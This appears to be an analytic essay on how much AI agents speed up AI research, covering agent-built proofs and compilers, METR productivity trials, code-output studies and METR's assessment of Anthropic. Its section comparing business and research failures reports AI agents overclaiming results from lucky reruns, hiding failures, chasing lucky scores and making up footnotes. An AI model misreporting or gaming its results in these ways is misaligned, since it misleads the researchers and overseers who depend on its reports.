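| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 (11 days) | The one-line statement of the theorem, existing libraries of formal mathematics and, after the failed attempts, Prove2Me | Occasional comments on priorities, and some encouragement. People wrote no mathematics |
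| Fermat's Last Theorem, later repeat (28.7 hours) | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, definitions and 47 lemmas proved in August | None from a researcher, but 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Classification of finite simple groups (24 days) | A blueprint based on 139 papers and books | Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents |

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the repeat, which used 1,000 agents and an ordinary shared database instead of Prove2Me. The repeat shows that newer models can organise themselves with less specialised help, though the 60 statements gave them much of the plan. One agent directed the other 999. This probably helped, because *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) found that agents cooperate well on clearly defined requests but poorly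 as long-lived equals with no clear hierarchy. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, most of them engineers.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Andrew Wiles had worked out how to prove the theorem in the 1990s. AI can also produce new mathematics, which is why Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with AI's work on the Riemann hypothesis. The Fermat project is still evidence that agents can keep a project on track when they know the goal and most of the steps, and every step is checked.

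The checker was essential because an undetected error in just one in a thousand theorems would have left about 30 errors in the proof. Software projects can have a similar safeguard. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention, they produced 100,000 lines of code that passed a demanding test, compiling the core of the Linux operating system.

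An AI laboratory could build a similar graph of questions and experiments, but its entries would be less reliable than proved theorems, because an improvement in a small model may vanish in a large one and a negative result may come from a bug. Agents that trusted the graph would build on its mistakes. Unlike the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem, the laboratory also wouldn't know in advance that the result it wanted existed.

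### Are these the failures that businesses see?

Some of the failures in AI research closely resemble failures in ordinary work:

| Failure | In business | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | Claude reported that its shop was doing well while it sold metal cubes at a loss. | Fable 5 reported an improvement that came from lucky reruns. |
| Abandoning a sound approach | Claude planned to end its staff discount, then offered it again within days. | Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after several negative experiments. |
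| Losing sight of the aim | OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, asked to transfer an article to another website, made up the footnotes. | Sol and Fable 5 looked for lucky scores when they were supposed to be looking for a better method. |

Overclaiming is the clearest fault that agents show in both kinds of work, and it has persisted across several generations of models. It makes every other failure worse. A client may notice a fake picture of a bathroom at once, but a researcher may have to repeat days of training to find out that an improvement isn't real.

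The agents on the Fermat project reported their results more honestly. When the last piece of the proof was finished, one of them told readers that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The model may have been more careful, or it may have had nothing to gain from exaggerating because a computer was about to recheck everything. If the recheck explains the difference, agents will be least honest about the research that is hardest to check.

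AI agents also lose sight of the aim both in research and in the broader economy, and newer models still do this. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for customers, includes advice on what to do when the model stops before the work is done, or when a coding agent repeats existing code instead of merging it. Researchers who use the same model will run into the same problems, and the repeated code is much like the duplication in the Fermat proof.

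Other failures mainly affect one kind of work. Epoch AI's February article cites METR's finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking on things, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to about three minutes. In Epoch AI's own trial, Claude couldn't copy a whole document from Google Docs, so it read the document one screenshot at a time. Such a failure could ruin a day's office work but would seldom stop an experiment that runs from typed commands.

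Hiding where an idea came from is mostly a problem in research. A business that wants faster software has little reason to care whether the method is new, but a laboratory that mistook Astra's version of SDPO for a new idea would badly overestimate how close it was to automating research.

Abandoning a sound approach can look the same in business and in research, but the cause is different. Claude had no good reason to bring back the discount, whereas Fable 5.1 had several negative results, which also lead human researchers to drop good ideas. A failed experiment can mean that the idea is bad, that the code has a bug or that one setting needs changing, and a clerk processing invoices rarely has to decide which. Better records wouldn't have solved this problem for Fable 5.1, because it already had its results and still had to judge whether the method or its own implementation was at fault.

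## Do digital work and expert users make the difference?

Even if agents can't yet carry out a whole research project, AI might still help AI researchers unusually well because their work is digital and they are expert users. Digital work clearly isn't enough by itself, since the best agent in the Center for AI Safety's July test failed on most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, which were also digital. Epoch AI has also tried newer models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But both tests measure what AI can do alone, not how much it helps an expert user.

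Programmers outside AI companies do nearly all their work on a computer. They are skilled, and many of them use the same models as AI researchers. Their employers lack most of the AI companies' other advantages, such as unreleased models. If digital work and expert users make the difference, these programmers should have gained a lot from AI.

### Experts who were slower with AI

The best early test went badly for AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and each task had a 50% chance of being assigned to allow AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

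Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Specialists in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and specialists in machine learning 38%.

This counts against the expert-user argument because experts are supposed to know when AI will help. The developers could choose not to use AI even on tasks that allowed it, so good judgement should have protected them from losing time. Their knowledge of the code also seemed to make AI less useful. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best, perhaps because someone who already knows the solution gains little from a suggestion but still has to read it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and said it didn't use important unwritten knowledge about their projects. An AI researcher working on a familiar training program could easily have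 the same trouble.

However, these developers were experts in their own code and only moderately experienced with AI. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, although the ones with Cursor experience lost about as much time as the rest. Becker and colleagues thought that better instructions, or training a model on a project's own code, might turn the slowdown into a speed-up. An AI company can do both more easily than a volunteer project. The trial was also small, with a confidence interval for the slowdown of 2% to 39%, and the models it tested are long out of date. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

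### Why the experiment stopped working

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers these numbers unreliable because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI saves 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up,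 the trial will show a saving of only 8%.

Other developers ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and so found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how large.

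Surveys avoid these problems but reintroduce the earlier one, that people misjudge their own gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Part of the gap may come from quick jobs that people wouldn't have bothered with before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that needed only a glance. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

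In the newest experiment, a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants used AI, but not the same model. They had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The task is real AI engineering, but it has an easily checked score, and comparing two models can't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

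### A company that ordered twice the output

An ordinary company provides better evidence of what happens over many months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where staff could use as much AI as they liked. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts).

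The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. A direct comparison of AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early users had been far more productive before they started using AI.

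After ten months, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The changes had become larger, and the share later reversed had not risen. AI caused only part of the increase. The researchers' main estimate is that it multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. Two other methods gave estimates below a 20% gain, though these probably understate an effect that grows with use.

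Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came later. Seniority made no clear difference among engineers. So skill with AI may matter more than skill at programming, which would favour AI companies, whose staff have a lot of practice using it. But the models were improving during the same months, and developers who were getting more done for other reasons would also have used more AI. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* reports that experience did matter in earlier data, up to the end of 2024, when experienced programmers got nearly all the benefit even though less experienced ones used AI more.

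AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which the projects were ten years old on average. Writing a new program for each experiment is probably more like working in the newer codebases, while maintaining a company's main training system may be more like working in the older ones.

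The extra output was cheap to produce. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, or about $19 for each pull request ($856/44.3). Reviewers' attention was scarcer. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. AI reviewers took over much of the work. Human reviewers looked at 89% of the changes before the push for AI and 68% by the end, and the proportion that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

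That makes the steady reversal rate less reassuring, because people can't reverse a mistake they haven't noticed. He and his colleagues also stress that the company was close to a best case for AI, and that counting code changes doesn't measure what the changes accomplished.

### More code, but few more products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the extra code further towards its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week of the previous year, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately.

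Code autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unsupervised brought it to 180%. But the gains shrank at each stage between writing code and publishing it. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions that people can install).

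Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps were appearing overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen, and a growing share attracted hardly any users. The researchers can't tell whether the apps were worse or users needed longer to find them.

For AI research, the weak growth in releases matters more than the apps without users. AI companies don't need an audience for their experiments, but the gain had already shrunk from 180% to 30% before customers were involved. However, the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code in AI research and can be useful even if it is run once and never published.

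### Why the slow steps set the pace

One would expect gains to shrink like this when AI speeds up only part of a job. Suppose a project takes ten hours, five for writing code and five for deciding what to write, reviewing it and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes half an hour and the project takes five and a half, making it about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding were instant, the project would still take five hours, so it could be at most twice as fast. Cutting the other work by 10% would save as much time as eliminating the last half-hour of coding.

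This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever has become easier. A researcher might run five quick experiments instead of spending an afternoon choosing the best one. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how well one kind of work can replace another. At zero, a job needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At higher values, more of one can make up for less of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between the output of each stage of software production and the human effort at the next.

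Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applies the idea to AI research. If coding was half of a researcher's time before AI and becomes *g* times faster, and the elasticity is σ, his formula for total uplift is

(0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

with √g as the result when σ is 1. It gives these speed-ups:

| Elasticity | Coding ten times faster | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
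| 0.25 | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |

The assumed elasticity matters little now but will matter a great deal once AI does the coding almost for free. Kwa argues that the elasticity is at least 0.5 in AI research. With fixed proportions, researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code as before, but Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much per person.

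I don't think that settles the matter, because lines of code are a poor measure of research. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, uplift is the square root of the increase in code. The developers studied by Demirer and colleagues wrote 17.3 times as many lines, which would imply an uplift of about 4.2, but they published only 1.3 times as many releases. Releases aren't a perfect measure of value either, but the difference is too large to ignore. Kwa warns that AI may write longer code for the same result, or code of little value.

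*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. In its model, machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and new ideas, but faster growth raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060 because the tasks that people still do limit growth. Jones and Tonetti call these numbers very preliminary. They based their estimates of past automation on answers from ChatGPT, and AI could take over research tasks much faster than earlier machines took over farming. The model still supports the argument that automating most of research is very different from automating all of it.

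### Which slow steps does AI research share?

Review is a problem in AI research too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (*Comprehension Audits*, 2026) examines pull requests in the public code of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. For contributors who appeared to run fleets of agents, the figure was below 30%. These contributors were already getting only about half their changes reviewed in early 2024, so agents don't explain the whole gap. Companies may also review their private code more carefully.

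A laboratory can skip review more often than a bank can, since nobody's money depends on a small experiment. But an undetected bug is harder to correct once other researchers have built on the result.

Deciding what to build is another slow step in both fields. When AI makes apps easier to build, people publish more apps that nobody wants, and researchers may likewise run more unnecessary experiments when AI makes them easier to write. The waste is worse in research because each experiment also uses scarce computing power, while an unpopular app uses very little.

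Compute for experiments limits the pace of AI research, but not the work of most software companies. Kwa cites a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of AI research is proportional to (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. With no extra compute, making researchers 1.8 times as fast would make research about 1.4 times as fast (1.8^0.55), and doubling the pace of research would require making them 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, but they illustrate why a laboratory could gain less from faster coding than an ordinary software company does.

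AI research avoids some of the slowest steps in business. A company that develops a better accounting program has to sell it, train its customers and perhaps satisfy a regulator before anyone benefits. A laboratory can use a better training method in its next run. It still needs customers to pay for its computers, and a regulator might delay the finished model, but neither has to approve each experiment.

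### What else do AI companies have?

The company that He and colleagues studied had skilled staff, a large AI budget and a determined boss. AI companies have four advantages that it lacked or had to a lesser degree.

One is access to models that nobody else can use yet. By 23 September, METR (2026) had assessed an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR published its findings on 9 November, so Anthropic had the stronger model at least several weeks before outsiders could read about it. Each lead ends when the model is released, but by then the company is usually working on the next one.

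AI companies also have far more computing power per person. They can have agents try ten approaches to a problem and keep the best, which makes up for some unreliability. Other firms could do more of this, since even a company with no spending limit used only $856 a month per developer. Few could afford the large training runs AI research requires, but they don't need them.

Staff at an AI company can change the tool they use, for instance by training the next model on the company's own code. Becker and colleagues suggested such training as one remedy for the slowdown in their trial. Other firms can improve a model's instructions and the software around it, but they can't make their own problems a priority in the main training of a leading model.

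Finally, AI companies are fairly free to reorganise their work. They tend to have newer code and fewer old procedures, and their managers want AI to do more of the research. This advantage is the easiest to lose, because code ages and companies add rules as they grow. It is also the easiest for other companies to copy. For example, the software company in He and colleagues' study rebuilt its review process around AI within months.

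AI companies keep some of their methods secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. This suggests that at least part of Anthropic's lead is know-how that competitors could use if they had it.

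| Advantage | Lasting or merely early? |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Early for any one model, but each new model renews the lead. It would grow if companies stopped releasing their best models. |
| Computing power per person | Mostly lasting for large experiments. Early for running agents, which other firms can pay for as prices fall. |
| Staff who can change the tools | Lasting for the main training of a model. Early for instructions and surrounding software. |
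| Freedom to reorganise work | Mostly early, since other firms can copy it and AI companies may lose it as they grow. |

Whether an AI company's advantage is early or lasting affects how to read disappointing results from ordinary software firms. If the advantage is only early, those results show roughly what AI companies could do some months ago, and they should improve as the same tools reach ordinary firms. If it is lasting, ordinary firms could keep getting modest gains while AI companies get large ones, even with equally skilled programmers. None of the four advantages removes the need to decide which experiments are worth running, so slow progress on that step in ordinary software firms would be a bad sign for AI research too.

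## What has happened inside the AI companies?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and reported on 5 November that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR thought AI was the main reason. This suggests that, at Anthropic at least, the faults that disappoint ordinary businesses do less damage in AI research. If they did as much, the company should have been getting little out of its own models.

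### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. It did not request or receive access to the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

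The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

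The unreleased models affected this result. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule this out. For a model that was never released to the public, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access.

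METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled, then on the simplest reading it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, which *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) gives as an example of progress becoming easier to make.

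### How far to trust "twice as fast"

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also missing. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure on trust. METR acknowledges that even the people who saw everything were unsure, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

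The estimates that outsiders can make depend on how they analyse the evidence. Other reasonable choices gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI raised the earlier rate by only about 30%.

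METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had negotiated with Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic had conflicting interests of its own. It was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors may like to hear that a company is speeding up, but Anthropic also has a reason to prefer an estimate below a twofold speedup. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much.

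Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version that METR read gave a central estimate slightly under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

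None of METR's variations gave a figure below one, so the scores support at least some acceleration, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular number. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, where checkable feedback helps AI most, and METR is uncertain to what extent faster progress on these tasks carries over to real work.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how they divide their computing power and how well people oversee AI agents. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research. The measure is meant to show how far AI is building the next version of itself.

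A quarter of the research is a lot to hand over, but it may not include much of the most important work. A company could let AI lead hundreds of small experiments while people keep making the three or four decisions that determine what the next model will be like. Extending the trend is risky for the same reason. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This works only if the research that people still lead is as easy to hand over as the research they have already handed over, and companies presumably delegate the easiest work first.

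OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents all day, often several at once, and they write code faster and run more experiments than before. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

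The word "intern" may suggest more independence than the system has. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it as closer to a layer of parallel workers around each researcher, with the researcher deciding what needs doing and dividing up the work. The amount of work OpenAI gives its agents is also a poor measure of how many researchers they could replace, because an agent might spend three days on something no researcher would have bothered to do.

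In November, OpenAI published a second set of measures, sorted into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include how much its staff use agents and how the agents' cost compares with that of human labour. The outputs include lines of code, the number of experiments and OpenAI's own capability index. Only the capability index measures whether the models are getting better, and so resembles what METR measured at Anthropic. The others can rise a lot without progress speeding up. OpenAI warned in September that research has many potential bottlenecks and probably won't speed up as much as its measures of activity rise.

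### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's best-known measure of activity is the amount of code merged per person, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under the square-root rule in Kwa's simplest model, that increase implies an uplift of about 2.8, if AI helped with nothing else.

The result hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution, although the elasticity matters a great deal when one starts from the speed of coding. Kwa's explanation is that different combinations of coding speed and time spent coding can produce the same increase in code. If code is a poor substitute for other research work, people will spend less time coding, so they must code much faster with AI to produce eight times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, they code 23 times as fast but spend only 17% of their time on it, and the hours they save make them 2.75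 times as productive overall. If code is an excellent substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it. With an elasticity of 3, they code 4.2 times as fast for 95% of the day and are 3.07 times as productive overall.

Kwa then looked for flaws in his estimate. AI probably helps less with difficult, high-stakes code than with simple scripts, and allowing for this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the true increase in code is 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to about two. But Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the growth. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters, when AI was already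 writing most of the code and its style had not changed much.

People may also write code because AI has made it fun. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built web interfaces they didn't need, and in one case redid a whole project's statistics for a single check. A reader of Kwa's note similarly objected that in product development, AI lets a team test more ideas for less money, but the team finds good ideas about as often as before. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

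Staff surveys give higher numbers. In March 2026, the median respondent to an Anthropic survey reported getting four times as much done with AI. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had cited an earlier staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the earlier survey provided little evidence either way.

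METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it, and METR reported something very similar six months later.

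### How AI can help so much and still fail alone

Anthropic's acceleration seems at first to conflict with AI's poor record on whole research projects. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, for example, agents fell far short of a human paper. METR found the same weakness inside Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

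METR's newest tests of public models also show the split between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that require judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and judgement tasks to METR's collection. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their results on tasks with checkable answers kept improving exponentially.

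A model that works badly alone can still be valuable under supervision. Suppose a research project has five tasks that each take a person ten hours. An agent succeeds at each task half the time, and the researcher needs an hour per task to explain it and check the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand.

- Working alone, the agent completes the project only 3% of the time (0.5^5).
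- With the agent's help, the researcher needs six hours per task on average (1 + 0.5 × 10), which makes the project about 1.7 times as fast.

If the agent's success rate rises to 80%, it still fails at two-thirds of projects when it works alone, but the researcher needs three hours per task and works 3.3 times as fast. The calculation assumes the researcher notices every failure. An agent that hides its failures, as Claude Fable 5 did with its lucky reruns, would take longer to check and would help less.

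AISI noted in late November 2026 that the work people still do is mostly work that can't be tested quickly, such as setting priorities and judging results. At OpenAI, people also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. All of the agents' work depends on these decisions, though they take up little of a researcher's time.

AI has shown the same faults inside the companies that make it as in the rest of the economy. It is unreliable and has poor judgement, but it has still produced a large speed-up at these companies because skilled people choose its tasks and catch many of its mistakes. Programmers elsewhere do some of this too, and they have also gained more than companies that tried to hand AI a whole job.

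### Who expected less

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had argued against Patel that AI could automate research without learning on the job, but he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz said that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either, and that he was surprised so many people were surprised.

Greenblatt's rough formula gives researchers' speed an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45. Under this formula, his forecast corresponds to researchers working 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast with no extra compute. In mid-2026, Kwa thought the 3.5-fold uplift needed for a doubling could come within about a year, and that it would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

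When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said that the acceleration was well short of a sustained doubling, and that AI was helping much more with engineering than with research judgement. Some economists expected even less acceleration. Davidson describes a strong version of their view, in which the scarcest input limits the pace of progress, so faster researchers make little difference unless they also get more chips.

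| Forecast or estimate | Date | How much faster AI progress would be, or was |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's forecast | For 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic, on Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Well short of twice, counting only AI's effect |
| Kwa's uplift of 2.5, put into Greenblatt's formula | Mid-2026 | About 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's public risk report | August 2026 | Significantly faster, but less than twice |
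| Anthropic, on Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| METR's assessment | November 2026 | About twice, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times |

The comparison is a little unfair to Greenblatt because METR's figure covers all causes of the acceleration, not just AI. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times is right, AI's contribution would be close to the top of his range. Still, METR's best guess is well above his forecast, and most of the other errors were also underestimates.

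These arguments for a small speed-up were based on how research works and drew little on business results. Patel's pessimism does draw on business, but it is about whether AI can do whole jobs. People still choose the research questions at Anthropic and OpenAI, so he could accept all of METR's findings and keep his forecast. Someone who had inferred from companies' failed AI pilots that AI would barely help researchers would have been badly wrong.

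### Revenue as a forecast

Business results can also support forecasts of fast automation. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used AI companies' revenue to forecast when AI would automate research. It reasoned that customers pay for useful work, so growing revenue indicates growing ability, and that an AI able to do much of the economy's work could probably do AI research too. This reasoning holds only if business success and progress in automating research go together, which pessimists also assume when they argue from disappointing pilots.

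Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

But part of this acceleration comes from adding two companies' revenue together. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of the total and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Total revenue will grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd therefore thinks the important question is whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it earns most of the revenue.

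The assumed growth rate makes a big difference to a forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to automate research when revenue reaches $3 trillion a year, a tenth of the $30 trillion used earlier for knowledge workers' wages. That is 30 times the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026. Revenue would reach $3 trillion in 1.6 years, or early 2028, at eightfold annual growth, and in 2.9 years, or mid-2029, at the 2024 rate of 3.2-fold. The $3 trillion threshold is also arbitrary, because nobody has seen research automation happen at any level of revenue.

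Revenue can also be a poor measure of a model's research ability. Competition from free models can push prices far below what the work is worth, so revenue may understate ability. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would also earn less from customers just as its research sped up. Revenue could overstate ability if millions of people paid for a pleasant assistant that was useless for research.

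In 2026, AI companies' revenue was a better guide to the pace of AI research than surveys of the companies that buy AI. Revenue grew several-fold in the same period that research sped up at Anthropic, while the share of McKinsey's respondents who credited AI with any earnings hardly changed. One year is very little evidence, but it shows that "business results" can support opposite forecasts depending on whether they are the sellers' or the buyers'. Sellers' revenue also affects research directly, unlike buyers' profits, because it pays for chips.

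### Experiment compute

A shortage of compute for experiments would slow down even a flawless AI researcher, and how severe that shortage will be can't be predicted from AI's results in a shop or a law firm.

A common way to model the shortage uses the same elasticity of substitution as before, this time between research labour and compute. Labour here means the work of people and AI together. Let *L* and *C* be the amounts of labour and compute relative to today, so that both start at 1. With equal weights, research output is

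(0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. If σ is 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ gets smaller as labour grows, and with unlimited labour it disappears. If compute stays at 1, what remains is 0.5^(1/ρ), or 2^(7/3), which is about 5. An endless supply of perfect AI researchers would therefore raise output only about fivefold.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.7 | Output if σ = 1 |
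|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
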